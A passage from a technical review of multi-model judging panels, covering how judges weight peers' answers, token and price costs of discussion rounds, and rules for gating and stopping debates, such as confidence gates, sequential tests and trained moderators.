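Suppose a judge's tally is 3 for its own answer and 2 for a peer's. If it adds a weight of 1 to its own answer and 3 to the peer's, the tallies become 4 and 5, and it chooses the peer's answer 56% of the time, even though it started out favouring its own. If it adds 1 to each, the tallies become 4 and 3, and it chooses the peer's answer 43% of the time.

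To make the weights equal, the researchers removed the labels that identified a participant's own answer. With Qwen2.5-32B on general-knowledge questions, the difference between the two rates fell from 61 percentage points to 2. In most of the tests with labels, participants favoured the peer's answer, although Mistral-7B favoured its own on grade-school maths.

That measurement shows whose answer a participant follows, not whether the answer is right. The participants were copies of one model, so a peer's answer was no more likely to be right than a participant's own, and treating the two equally wouldn't by itself raise accuracy. Equal treatment might preserve some independence by slowing agreement. But in a larger panel, a judge that doesn't know who the others are can still see that four of them chose B, and may follow them.

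New evidence helped much more than any of these changes to the discussion. In the study of communication failures, letting participants retrieve documents cut the share of wrong final answers from 74.6% to 36.4% on the two question sets that require combining facts. A single judge might benefit from the documents just as much, so this isn't evidence for discussion. But it suggests that when judges disagree about a fact, looking it up is likely to help more than another round of argument.

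## What does an extra round cost?

When seven copies of one model compare a typical pair of answers, one round of discussion costs about 1.6 times as much as the initial vote. It needs the same number of calls but about twice as much input, and it delays the verdict by one exchange. These ratios depend on the lengths of the item and the replies, and most of all on how much the judges reason before answering.

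### The cost formula

A model remembers nothing between requests, as Anthropic explains in its documentation for the programming tool Claude Code. Every call must therefore include everything the judge needs to read. Suppose a panel has n judges, the item and instructions take up q tokens, and each reply takes up r tokens. In round 0, each judge reads only the item, so the panel reads nq tokens and writes nr. In a later round, each judge also reads the n replies from the round before:

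input per round = n(q + nr)

output per round = nr

If the judges reread the whole discussion instead, each one has tn replies to read in round t. The totals for R rounds, not counting round 0, are:

input with last-round replies = Rn(q + nr)

input with full history = Rnq + n²r × R(R + 1) / 2

The input grows in proportion to the number of rounds if judges see only the last round's replies, and with the square of that number if they see the full history. Both formulas also contain n², because each of the n judges reads the replies of all the others.

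### A worked example

Hu and colleagues report that the average JudgeBench item has about 1,147 tokens and the average reply from Gemma-3-4B has about 174. The table applies the formula to these lengths to give an estimate for their panel of seven.

| Tokens per item | Input, last-round replies | Input, full history | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 0 | 8,000 | 8,000 | 1,200 |
| Round 1 | 16,600 | 16,600 | 1,200 |
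| Round 2 | 16,600 | 25,100 | 1,200 |
| Round 3 | 16,600 | 33,700 | 1,200 |
| Rounds 1 to 3 together | 49,700 | 75,300 | 3,700 |
| Rounds 1 to 10 together | 165,700 | 550,100 | 12,200 |

In the pseudocode in Hu and colleagues' paper, judges see only the previous round's replies. Compared with passing on the full history, this cuts input by a third over three rounds and by 70% over ten.

The paper measures computation for JudgeBench as 1,321 tokens, but that total covers only one item and one reply. A seven-judge discussion that runs from round 0 to round 3 uses about 62,600 tokens, or 47 times as many. The item lengths also seem to leave out the judging instructions, since the average sports statement has only nine tokens. Instructions as long as the paper's for LLMBar, about 200 words, would add a little over a tenth to the input of each JudgeBench round.

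Discussion increases input by a larger factor on short items, because the replies make up more of what the judges read. LLMBar items average 324 tokens and the replies 129, so a round of discussion needs 3.8 times as much input as round 0, compared with 2.1 times on JudgeBench. Showing judges less of one another's reasons reduces the input. Shu's limit of 400 characters per peer, or roughly 100 tokens, would cut the input of a JudgeBench round from 16,600 tokens to about 12,200.

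### From tokens to money

Providers charge separately for input and output. The next table uses Anthropic's prices from November 2026, listed in *Claude Fable 5.2* and *Prompt caching*, and OpenAI's from October, listed in *Flagship models*. It assumes that every model writes replies as short as Gemma's and splits text into tokens in the same way.

| Model | Price per million tokens, input / output | Round 0, 1,000 items | Each later round, last-round replies | Round 3, full history |
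|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $141 | $227 | $398 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $113 | $181 | $318 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $57 | $91 | $159 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol | $2 / $10 | $28 | $45 | $80 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $1.41 | $2.27 | $3.98 |

Output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens for all seven models, so a round costs 1.6 times as much as the initial vote whichever model is used. The choice of model affects cost far more than the number of rounds. Ten rounds with Haiku 5.5, including round 0, would cost about $24 per 1,000 items, less than the initial vote of a Sonnet 5.5 panel.

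Anthropic halves its prices for requests that it processes asynchronously in batches, according to its *Pricing*. A grader with thousands of items could send round 0 for all of them as one batch, then round 1 as another. Three rounds of discussion would take four batches, and each would have to finish before the next could start.

### Paying less for repeated text

Each round repeats text that the judges have already read, which providers discount through prompt caching. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store the beginning of a prompt. When a later prompt begins with exactly the same text, that part usually costs a tenth of the normal price, but a twentieth on Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 and a fortieth on Fable 5.2. OpenAI also charges 1.25 times the normal price for storage, and a tenth or a twentieth for reuse.

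Caching helps most when judges reread the full history, because each round adds its replies to the end of a transcript that the provider has already stored. If reusing stored tokens costs a tenth of the normal price, three rounds of full history on JudgeBench cost as much as about 39,000 ordinary input tokens, including storage charges, instead of 75,300. When judges see only the last round's replies, only the item stays the same between rounds, and storing it reduces the cost from 49,700 tokens to about 30,000. Full history is still more expensive, but the difference falls from about 26,000 tokens to about 9,000.

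A panel gets these savings only if the text that stays the same between rounds comes before the text that changes. Hu and colleagues' follow-up prompt puts the other judges' replies before the item, so the prompt changes near its start in every round and the provider can't reuse the stored item. Putting the instructions and the item first would fix this.

Short items may not qualify for caching. OpenAI caches only passages of at least 1,024 tokens, according to documentation from Concentrate AI, a third party. Spring (2025), a software project that supports Anthropic's models, listed minimums of 1,024 to 4,096 tokens for the Claude models of the time. The average JudgeBench item is just over 1,024 tokens, and the average LLMBar item is well under that.

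The stored text becomes available only once the first response has begun, so seven judges that start at the same moment can't share it. Sending one judge's request slightly before the others saves money but adds a short delay. By default, Anthropic keeps the text for five minutes from the start of the request that last used it, so a slow round or a wait between batches could erase the saving.

### Hidden reasoning can dominate the bill

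Many current models write out reasoning before they reply. The other judges never see this text, so it adds nothing to the next round's input, but providers bill it as output. If each judge writes h tokens of hidden reasoning, the output per round becomes n(r + h) tokens.

Suppose h is 2,000, which would not be unusual. On JudgeBench, the seven judges then produce about 15,200 output tokens per round instead of 1,200. At Sonnet 5.5's prices, a round for 1,000 items costs $185 instead of $45, and output accounts for 82% of the $185. Caching can save little here because it applies only to input. A round also costs nearly the same as the initial vote (1.1 times as much), because the judges reason in round 0 too.

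Users can control some of this cost by adjusting the model's reasoning effort. GPT-6 Astra has five settings, from low to max, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. A panel might use a high setting in round 0 and a lower one afterwards, though this could make judges worse at checking one another's claims. The price per token is a poor guide to a reasoning model's cost. OpenAI reports that Astra had a lower estimated cost per task than earlier models despite its higher token prices, and that it used far fewer output tokens in several evaluations. Running a few dozen items and checking the bill gives a better estimate.

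### Why waiting time follows different rules

Judges can work in parallel within a round, but no judge can start the next round until the others have replied. A round therefore takes as long as its slowest judge, and the whole discussion takes the sum of those times.

Suppose a judge usually replies in 4 seconds but takes 12 seconds on one call in ten, independently of the others, for an average of 4.8 seconds. With seven judges, the chance that at least one is slow is 52%. Each round lasts until the slowest judge replies, so it takes 8.2 seconds on average. Round 0 plus three rounds of discussion make 28 calls and take about 33 seconds. A vote of 28 judges would make the same number of calls but finish in about 12 seconds, because all the calls can run at once.

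If the judges speak in turn, as Chan and colleagues' referees do by default, no calls run in parallel, so the same 28 would take more than two minutes.

Customers can pay more to shorten this wait. According to Anthropic, Fable 5.2 has a fast mode that runs up to 2.5 times as fast at double the price. The wait hardly matters for a grader that works overnight, but even a single round may take too long for one that checks a chatbot's response before the user sees it.

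### Estimates against measured use

The most detailed cost breakdown comes from *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, by Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026). (This is a different Hu from the one who ran the seven-judge experiments.) They tested Llama 3.1 8B on 300 questions that require combining facts from several passages. In the debate, two copies of the model answered (round 0), rebutted each other (round 1) and made closing statements (round 2). A moderator then gave the final answer, bringing the total to seven calls.

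| Method | Calls | Input tokens (estimated) | Output tokens (median) | Cost per question | Cost of 10,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 1 | 2,000 | 9 | $0.00044 | $4.42 |
| Vote of three | 3 | 6,000 | 26 | $0.00133 | $13.26 |
| Debate | 7 | 14,000 | 518 | $0.00319 | $31.94 |

The debate cost 2.4 times as much as the vote, close to the ratio of their calls. But Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi measured only the output tokens. They estimated the input tokens by multiplying the number of calls by 2,000, and added nothing for the text that the participants reread. The input part of the formula starts from the same multiplication, so the table can't confirm it.

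The omitted rereading could add at most about 2,600 input tokens, or 19%, because five of the seven calls came after the opening answers and the typical debate's measured output was only 518 tokens in total. When items are long and replies are short, multiplying the number of calls by the item's length gives a reasonable first estimate.

The measurements also show that r varies. The three voters wrote about 9 tokens each, while the calls in the debate averaged 74, because debaters have to argue for an answer and voters can just give one. Round 0 of a discussion can therefore use more tokens than a plain vote with the same number of calls. Reply lengths also changed during the debate, with the rebuttals using about 85% of their token allowance and the closing statements and verdict using about 15% of theirs.

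Amazon charged the same price per token for this model's input and output, so output made up less than 4% of the debate's cost. If output cost five times as much as input, as it does with the newer models, it would make up about 16%.

A few discussions can also use far more computation than the average suggests. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Reasoning*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran several methods on grade-school science questions with Pangu-7B, a small open model. Some debates ran to about 70,000 tokens, and question length explained little of the variation in token use. These counts include each message only once, so they leave out the extra computation needed to reread messages.

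Li and colleagues found that failures were concentrated among the questions with the highest token use, which they attribute to the model struggling with hard questions. In Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi's debates, wrong answers took a median of 547 output tokens and right answers 475. Capping the length of each reply limits token use, and so does a rule for ending discussions early, like the one in Lin and colleagues' safety grader.

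### The price of one more correct verdict

The cost of the extra rounds per corrected verdict shows the diminishing returns more clearly. Suppose a panel of Sonnet 5.5 judges gained as much on JudgeBench as Hu and colleagues' Gemini panel did (about 1.5 points in the first three rounds and 0.5 in up to seven more). Assume also last-round replies, no caching and no hidden reasoning.

For 1,000 items, the first three rounds would cost $136 and add about 15 correct verdicts, or roughly $9 per additional correct verdict. The next seven would cost $317 and add about five, or nearly $70 each. Both gains are small enough to be noise, so the true cost per additional correct verdict could be much higher. Stopping the discussion once the judges agree would cost less. With 2,000 tokens of hidden reasoning per reply, both costs per verdict would roughly quadruple.

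## When should a discussion start, and when should it stop?

A discussion is worth starting only on items where the initial vote is likely to be wrong, and the evidence so far favours stopping it as soon as the judges agree, or after a few rounds if they don't. Most of the more elaborate rules that researchers have built for these two decisions save a lot of computation compared with discussing every item at length. But in the test with the strongest models, a plain vote without discussion used even less computation and was at least as accurate.

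### Debating only when the first answer looks doubtful

Gating means deciding from the round 0 output whether to discuss an item. *Debate Only When Necessary* (Eo, Moon and colleagues, 2025) uses a gate called DOWN, which needs only one model's answer instead of a full round 0. The gate computes a confidence score, which is the average probability the model gave to the tokens it wrote. For example, an answer of four tokens with probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.70 and 0.85 has a confidence of 0.85. If the score is above a threshold, the system accepts the answer after that single call. Otherwise two more models answer, and all three read one another's answers and confidence scores, revise their answers and vote, for a total of six calls.

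The table averages results for five models, from Llama-3.1-8B to Qwen-2.5-72B. MUSR has 756 questions about short narratives such as murder mysteries, and the StrategyQA set has 229 yes-or-no questions that require several unstated steps.

| Method | MUSR accuracy (%) | Calls | StrategyQA accuracy (%) | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 52.8 | 1 | 75.1 | 1 |
| Vote of nine answers | 53.1 | 9 | 74.8 | 9 |
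| One round of debate on every question | 53.3 | 6 | 76.0 | 6 |
| DOWN | 54.7 | 1.4 | 76.1 | 2.3 |

DOWN made 76% fewer calls than full debate on MUSR and 62% fewer on StrategyQA, with no loss of accuracy. It is less clear that the gate caused the small gains in accuracy. With Llama-3.3-70B, DOWN averaged 1.02 calls on MUSR, so it debated only three or four of the 756 questions. Yet it got about 11 more questions right than the same model answering alone. Debate could account for at most four of those, so DOWN's first answers must have been better than the baseline's, perhaps because of a different prompt.

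The threshold is another weak point. Eo and colleagues chose it from 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 with a formula that rewards both accuracy and skipped debates, and measuring accuracy requires labelled questions. Average token probability is a crude measure of doubt, because a fluent wrong answer can score highly.

### Predicting which answers a debate will fix

Fan, Yoon and Ji (2026), in *iMAD*, found this problem. Confidence scores clustered near the top of the scale, and wrong answers sometimes scored higher than right ones. In their alternative gate, the first model answers, argues for a different answer, and states its confidence in each. A program then extracts 41 features from the text, such as hedging words, contrasts and readability, and a small neural network turns them into a score between 0 and 1. A score below 0.7 triggers a debate.

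Fan and colleagues trained the network on two sets of questions and tested it on six others, with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the main model. The debate was adversarial and had three participants, so the results don't transfer directly to peer discussion. The next table shows how often debate changed a single model's answer, as a percentage of all questions.

| Question set | Debate everything: corrected / spoiled | Share debated with iMAD | iMAD: corrected / spoiled |
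|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine (MedQA) | 11.9 / 6.6 | 13.5 | 7.1 / 1.7 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 6.9 / 4.2 | 7.5 | 3.4 / 1.1 |
| Grade-school maths (GSM8K) | 19.1 / 14.0 | 21.9 | 16.2 / 2.7 |
| Images and outside knowledge (OKVQA) | 4.9 / 3.4 | 4.4 | 2.6 / 0.6 |
| Everyday images (VQA-v2) | 9.2 / 5.7 | 7.2 | 4.3 / 0.4 |
| School science (ScienceQA) | 7.9 / 4.5 | 10.1 | 5.7 / 0.9 |

On average, the gate kept about two-thirds of the corrections and only a fifth of the damage. Its accuracy averaged 86.4%, compared with 84.7% for debating every question, 82.2% for a vote of five answers and 81.1% for a single answer. It used about 2,050 tokens per question, 64% fewer than debating every question and 73% fewer than the vote. The paper's headline reduction of 92% is relative to a design that uses much more computation, in which five models debate in groups.

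Most of the gate's accuracy gain over full debate comes from the maths problems. Without them, the gate averages 86.7% and full debate 86.3%. The maths result is suspicious, because Gemini 2.0 Flash alone solved only 71.3% of the problems, while the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B solved 87.1% of similar problems in Choi and colleagues' tests. Fan and colleagues capped replies at 512 tokens, so some of the first answers marked wrong may have been cut off or badly formatted.

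With a fixed confidence threshold of 0.8, DOWN averaged 82.3%, about the same as the vote of five, using a quarter of the tokens. The saving is useful, but the accuracy suggests that confidence alone misses most of the answers that a debate could fix.

### Disagreement shows where there is little to lose

A simpler signal is disagreement in the vote the panel has already taken at round 0. If the judges disagree, the vote is more likely to be wrong. Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi tested this signal in May 2026 on the 300 questions from their cost comparison. They took three answers to each question from one model, grouped the questions by how much the answers differed, and compared the vote with the debate within each group.

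The table shows how debate changed right and wrong votes in each group. The number of right votes comes from the paper's accuracy figures.

| Model and initial answers | Questions | Wrong votes corrected | Right votes spoiled | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, all the same | 127 | 17 of 61 (28%) | 18 of 66 (27%) | −1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, two against one | 99 | 14 of 56 (25%) | 17 of 43 (40%) | −3 |
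| Llama 3.1 8B, all different | 74 | 16 of 62 (26%) | 2 of 12 (17%) | +14 |
| Ministral 3 8B, all the same | 98 | 5 of 26 (19%) | 8 of 72 (11%) | −3 |
| Ministral 3 8B, two against one | 109 | 8 of 52 (15%) | 16 of 57 (28%) | −8 |
| Ministral 3 8B, all different | 93 | 14 of 75 (19%) | 9 of 18 (50%) | +5 |

Debate helped overall only when all three answers differed. Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi conclude that disagreement identifies questions on which debate is safe, but not the ones on which it is useful. Debate corrected about a quarter of Llama's wrong votes and a sixth to a fifth of Ministral's, however much the answers differed. But when all three answers differed, the vote was right less than 20% of the time, so there were few right votes for debate to overturn.

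The researchers then used this signal as a gate, so that the models debated only when all three answers differed. For Llama, accuracy was 45.0%, compared with 40.3% for the vote and 43.7% for debating every question. For Ministral, it was 50.7%, compared with 49.0% and 47.0%. The gate was 1.3 and 1.7 points more accurate than the better fixed method for each model, but neither gain was statistically significant. Machine-learning classifiers that also used the lengths of the question and passages did no better, though 300 questions are too few to train them well.

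Perfect gating would have gained far more, beating the better fixed method by 12.3 points for Llama and 9.0 for Ministral. Much of that gain would come from questions where the initial answers give no sign that the vote is wrong. According to the paper's abstract, 66% of Llama's successful debates were on questions where the vote was unanimous but wrong. In the results, that figure (31 of 47) also includes two-against-one splits, and unanimous votes account for 36% of the successful debates.

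Asking the model to criticise its own answers didn't find these cases either. For each of Llama's 127 unanimous answers, the researchers asked it for one reason the answer might be wrong, and then whether to keep or change the answer. Llama changed all 127, including the 66 that were right, so the test couldn't identify which answers needed a debate. Llama may have been too ready to change its answers when challenged, or the wording of the prompt may have pushed it towards "change". Fan and colleagues' gate also uses self-criticism, but it measures how the criticism is written instead of relying on the model's decision.

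When three judges grade by choosing between A and B, they can't give three different answers, so the case in which debate helped never arises. If they disagree, they split two to one, which is where debate did the most harm in this experiment. Discussing every split vote may still help judges that are better at recognising a good argument, but this can't be assumed.

The rescue and damage rates from the section on theory also show which groups of items are worth discussing. Discussion raises accuracy in a group if the initial vote's accuracy there is below this level:

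break-even accuracy = rescue rate / (rescue rate + damage rate)

Suppose discussion corrects 30% of the wrong votes in a group and turns 5% of the right ones wrong. The break-even accuracy is 0.30 / 0.35, or 86%, so discussing split votes that are right 65% of the time raises accuracy. If discussion instead turns 20% of right votes wrong, the break-even falls to 60%, and discussing the same split votes lowers accuracy. Both rates can differ between groups, so they have to be estimated from a labelled sample of each group.

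### Stopping when the judges agree or stop moving

The simplest reason to end a discussion is that the judges all agree. Hu and colleagues include a check for unanimity in the basic procedure for their seven-judge panels, and it requires no labels or extra calls. In their pseudocode, however, the first check comes after round 1, so even a panel that agreed from the start has to discuss the item once. Checking at round 0 as well would let such a panel skip the discussion.

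Most panels in those experiments were unanimous by round 2, so the rule would usually end a discussion early. If a panel agreed on the wrong answer, the rule would make that mistake final, but more discussion would rarely correct it because no judge is left arguing for a different answer.

A panel can't become unanimous if one judge keeps dissenting, so a second simple rule is to stop when the discussion is no longer changing. Lin and colleagues' safety grader stops when an argument largely repeats an earlier one, as well as when the critic and defender give matching risk levels. *12 Angry AI Agents* (2026), a simulation of a twelve-member jury, ends a deliberation after three votes in a row in which no juror changes position.

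Waiting for three votes without a change takes 36 speaking turns, and the GPT-4o juries lasted only 44 to 64 turns on average. More than half of a typical deliberation therefore only confirmed that no one would change their vote. A grader could stop after one unchanged round instead of three, at the risk of cutting off a judge that would have changed its vote later. That risk should be small, since most changes come in the first few rounds.

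Agreement can't end a debate in D3, whose advocates have fixed sides, so D3 stops on a budget instead.

### Waiting for the whole panel's accuracy to settle

Hu and colleagues also propose a statistical rule that ends the discussion once the judges' accuracy on a set of items has stopped changing. After each round, the rule counts how many of the seven judges are right on each item and fits a curve to those counts.

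The curve is a mixture of two Beta-Binomial distributions. In a Beta-Binomial distribution, each item has its own probability ψ that a judge gets it right. These probabilities follow a Beta distribution, whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. The chance that s of k judges are right is then:

BB(s; k, α, β) = C(k, s) × B(s + α, k − s + β) / B(α, β)

C(k, s) is the number of ways to choose s judges from k, and B is a standard function that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If α and β are both 1, every count from zero to seven is equally likely. If both are close to zero, nearly every item has either no correct judges or seven. The mixture gives one such distribution a weight w and the other a weight 1 − w, so it can describe hard and easy items separately:

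P(s judges right) = w × BB(s; k, α₁, β₁) + (1 − w) × BB(s; k, α₂, β₂)

An algorithm called expectation-maximisation finds the five values (w and the two pairs of α and β) that best fit the counts. The rule then compares the fitted distribution of ψ with the one from the previous round, using the same Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic as before:

D_t = the largest value of |F_t(ψ) − F_(t−1)(ψ)|

F_t(ψ) is the share of items whose probability is at most ψ after round t, and D_t is the largest gap between F_t and F_{t−1} at any ψ. Suppose 38% of items have a probability of 0.5 or less after round 2, and 35% do after round 3. The gap at ψ = 0.5 is 0.03, so D₃ is 0.03 if no other gap is larger. Discussion stops when D_t is below 0.05 for two rounds in a row. The rule requires two rounds because Hu and colleagues saw some panels settle briefly and then start changing again.

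The rule counts correct verdicts, so it works only on items whose right answers are already known. The paper doesn't address this problem. The rule also compares distributions over many items, so it gives one stopping round for a whole dataset and doesn't show whether a particular item needs more discussion. A user who has the right answers could instead measure accuracy after each round. The rule is therefore better suited to choosing a round limit on a labelled sample than to running a grader on new items. Counting votes for the majority verdict would avoid the need for labels, but Hu and colleagues didn't test that version.

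Across the 22 pairings of model and benchmark, the rule stopped the discussion after 5.1 rounds on average, and accuracy was on average 0.34 points lower than with ten rounds.

Ten rounds is an extravagant baseline, however. The paper also compares the rule with a fixed limit of three rounds, using Gemini-2.0-Flash:

| Benchmark | Rounds under the rule | Accuracy under the rule (%) | Accuracy after 3 rounds (%) | Gain (points) |
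|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench (sports) | 4 | 81.70 | 81.40 | 0.30 |
| JudgeBench | 6 | 67.74 | 67.60 | 0.14 |
| LLMBar | 5 | 81.33 | 81.30 | 0.03 |
| TruthfulQA | 5 | 73.81 | 73.40 | 0.41 |
| MLLM-Judge | 5 | 68.63 | 68.20 | 0.43 |
| JudgeAnything | 8 | 85.71 | 85.10 | 0.61 |

Hu and colleagues write that the rule was at least as accurate "while using fewer rounds on average", but in their own results it used more rounds on all six benchmarks, 5.5 on average. Accuracy rose by an average of 0.32 points, or about three more correct verdicts per 1,000 items, which is far less than the margin of error. On JudgeBench, at the Sonnet 5.5 prices used earlier, the three extra rounds would cost nearly $100 per additional correct verdict.

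Loosening the threshold makes little difference. On JudgeBench, a threshold of 0.01 never stopped the discussion within ten rounds, 0.05 stopped it after six, and even 0.20 stopped it only after four. A fixed limit of three rounds used less computation than every setting tested.

### A sequential test for agreement

*Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Morandi, 2026) adapts a test that the statistician Abraham Wald published in the 1940s for deciding when to stop collecting data. Unlike the previous rule, this method sets the stopping point separately for each item. After each round, another model reads the participants' positions and scores how closely they agree, from 0 to 1. The test then determines whether that score is more typical of a discussion that has converged or one that has not.

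To answer this, it needs two probability curves from earlier discussions. One, f₁, describes the scores of discussions that have converged, and the other, f₀, describes the scores of those that haven't. The test adds up the logarithm of their ratio over the rounds so far:

Λ = log[f₁(s₁) / f₀(s₁)] + log[f₁(s₂) / f₀(s₂)] + …

A positive total Λ favours convergence. For error rates of 5% in each direction, the test stops and accepts the answer when Λ reaches log(0.95 / 0.05), or 2.94, which means odds of 19 to 1. At −2.94, it stops and reports that the participants aren't converging. Between these values, it runs another round, up to a limit.

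In one of Morandi's examples, f₁ is a Beta distribution with an average score of 0.67 and f₀ is one with an average of 0.37. A score of 0.85 is about 111 times as likely under f₁ as under f₀, so Λ is 4.71 and the discussion stops at once. A score of 0.20 gives −3.93, which also stops the discussion, but without agreement. A score of 0.65 gives only about 1.50, so the discussion continues for another round. A second score of 0.65 brings the total to 2.99, just enough to stop.

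The 5% error rates hold only if the scores from successive rounds are independent, but they aren't, because each round builds on the last. In Morandi's simulations, strong correlation between rounds raised the error rates to around 7%, so this seems a minor problem. It matters much more whether the scores carry any information about correctness.

Morandi tested the method in May 2026 with GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as participants. Claude Opus 4.6 was also the scorer. Each task had 200 questions, plus 40 others for fitting the curves. For this test, Morandi fitted f₁ to discussions that ended with the right answer and f₀ to those that ended with the wrong one.

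Morandi counts the independent answers, which are round 0 in this report, as round 1. The paper's "fixed five rounds" therefore include four rounds of discussion, and its limit of eight allows seven.

| Task and measure | Initial vote | Four rounds on every item | Sequential test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school maths (GSM8K): accuracy | 99.0% | 99.0% | 97.0% |
| Calls per item | 3 | 15 | 4.06 |
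| Seconds per item | 10.0 | 42.2 | 12.1 |
| General knowledge (MMLU): accuracy | 94.4% | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| Calls per item | 3 | 15 | 31.96 |
| Seconds per item | 12.0 | 52.5 | 116.1 |

On maths, the test almost never allowed any discussion, stopping after an average of 1.01 rounds in Morandi's numbering. It therefore used 73% fewer calls than four rounds of discussion, but more than the initial vote alone, because it added a fourth call to check for agreement. The two-point drop in accuracy is within the margin of error, about 4.4 points for a difference between two methods.

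On general knowledge, the test let the discussion run to the limit on 99.5% of items. It made 2.1 times as many calls as the fixed discussion and more than ten times as many as the initial vote, with no gain in accuracy. On the 40 calibration questions, discussions that ended with the right answer had an average agreement score of 0.93, and those that ended with the wrong answer had an average of 0.95. The scores were high either way, so the test could not use them to choose between the two curves and kept the discussion going.

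Agreement among judges is a useful reason to stop only where it predicts correctness. It predicts correctness better on maths problems, where wrong answers rarely match, than on multiple-choice questions or pairwise grading, where they often do. Discussion makes agreement less reliable, because some of it may come from judges copying each other.

Morandi presents the general-knowledge result as a useful warning, since the calibration reveals the problem before a full run. That is a sensible use of the method, but 40 questions are too few to estimate what a failed discussion looks like when the models are this accurate. At 99% accuracy, the models would get fewer than one of the 40 wrong on average, and at 94% only two or three.

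The paper also lists figures for JudgeBench, but these come from simulated scores, and no model judged any JudgeBench item. Morandi chose the curves that produced the scores so that the average number of rounds would match a planned figure. The reported 98.2% is how often the test identified which curve had produced the scores, so it does not measure the accuracy of verdicts.

The same paper simulates two simpler stopping rules, one that stops when the agreement score reaches 0.85 and one that stops when the score changes by no more than 0.05 between rounds. The second did no better than chance, but this was guaranteed because the simulation drew each round's score independently of the last. In a real discussion, a stable score may well mean that the participants have stopped changing their minds, so the comparison isn't evidence against simple stopping rules.

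### Leaving some items undecided

A stopping rule can also end a discussion without a verdict and pass the item to a person. Morandi's lower threshold allows this, and it is central to two other papers from 2026.

In *From Debate to Decision* (2026), different models state a probability for each possible answer as they debate. Conformal prediction turns these probabilities into a set of plausible answers, using labelled examples to make sure that the set contains the right answer as often as the user requires. If only one answer remains in the set, the system acts on it. If there are several, the case goes to human review. Among the cases that each method settled before the final round, this approach was up to 22.1 points more accurate than stopping at consensus. The paper attributes this gain to a selection effect, in which the system left undecided the cases it was likely to get wrong,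 rather than to better reasoning by the models.

*Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (2026) describes a method that compares the discussion so far with similar labelled discussions. It estimates how often those ended with the correct answer, subtracts a margin for uncertainty, and stops the discussion once the result passes a threshold. This addresses the main weakness of using agreement as the signal to stop, because a unanimous verdict isn't enough if similar panels were often wrong.

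This method needs a lot of labelled data. Suppose 95 of 100 similar discussions ended correctly. Hoeffding's inequality, the standard bound that the paper uses, gives a margin of 12 points at 95% confidence, so the lower bound on accuracy is only 83%. With 475 correct out of 500, the margin is still 5.5 points. Checking after every round widens these margins. The estimate also assumes that discussions that look similar have similar chances of being right.

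### Training a model to end the discussion

The most complex approach trains a model to decide whether to continue the discussion. In *Meta-Moderator* (Hu, Wan and colleagues, August 2026), two models answer a question and discuss it for up to five rounds. After each round, including round 0, a trained moderator reads their latest responses and either asks for another round or stops and gives the final answer.

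The moderator learned by trial and error on discussions of 1,000 questions, half grade-school maths and half general knowledge. For each discussion state, it generated eight decisions, and training made the ones with above-average rewards more likely. A decision earned rewards for three things:

- following the required format
- stopping if at least one participant had the right answer, or continuing if neither did
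- giving the right final answer, if it chose to stop

The second reward requires known answers during training, but the finished moderator works without them. The table averages results over five sets of reasoning questions, three of which were not used in training. The same model served as both participants and moderator, and the token counts are for Llama.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B accuracy (%) | Qwen-2.5-7B accuracy (%) | Tokens per question |
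|---|---|---|---|
| One model, reasoning step by step | 52.8 | 51.7 | 500 |
| Discussion, then a vote | 52.0 | 53.5 | 15,400 |
| Discussion until consensus | 53.1 | 53.5 | 14,700 |
| Discussion with an untrained moderator | 52.7 | 56.5 | 12,100 |
| Discussion with the trained moderator | 57.3 | 60.8 | 7,000 |

The trained moderator was the most accurate on average and used less than half as many tokens as discussion followed by a vote. It still used about 15 times as many tokens as a single model, plus a one-time 11.25 million to generate the training discussions.

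The gain depended on the trained Llama moderator both stopping the discussion and choosing the answer. Hu, Wan and colleagues found that this combination reached an average accuracy of 57.3%. When the moderator only decided when to stop and a vote chose the answer, accuracy was 52.3%, about the same as for an ordinary discussion with a vote. When the moderator chose the answer after a fixed three rounds, accuracy was 51.9%. A moderator that does both can end the discussion when it recognises a right answer, before the participants abandon it.

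The errors fit this explanation. Across the five sets, the untrained moderator gave a wrong final answer 185 times after a participant had already proposed the right one, compared with 45 times for the trained moderator. In one case, both participants began with the right answer, "friendship". The untrained moderator let them continue, and chose "luxury" after one of them argued for it by elimination. The trained moderator stopped the discussion earlier and chose "friendship".

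These comparisons leave out the initial vote, and a vote between two participants is a weak baseline because it can't settle a disagreement. With three Llama participants, the trained moderator still averaged 56.2%, compared with 50.0% for a vote after discussion. Some of the gain may come from formatting, though, because a moderator rewarded for matching reference answers may learn to write them in the expected form. Apart from a set of only 83 competition problems, the Qwen panel improved most over a vote on 500 advanced maths problems, where accuracy rose 15 points, from 14.4% to 29.4%. Choi and colleagues found that the method of extracting answers can change scores by more than 15 points.

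The training method would need changes before it could help a panel that grades pairs of answers. When two judges disagree about whether A or B is better, one of them must be right, so the second reward would teach the moderator to stop at every disagreement and continue only when both judges agreed on the wrong answer. This is nearly the reverse of the usual rule, and the moderator would have to settle every split verdict alone.

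## Is the same compute better spent on more judges or a stronger one?

Extra rounds of discussion are usually a worse use of compute than a few more votes, a stronger judge or a clearer prompt. This conclusion rests largely on studies of question answering, because researchers have rarely compared discussion among judges with another use of the same budget. The closest test with judges is D3, the trial-style system introduced earlier, which can use its tokens for more advocates or more rounds.

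### Breadth and depth in D3

Harrasse and colleagues built two procedures. In the broad one, three advocates for each answer write arguments in parallel, and a model merges each side's arguments into one defence. A judge scores both defences on six criteria, such as accuracy and clarity. Five jurors then read the whole record and vote, and the judge's scores break any tie.

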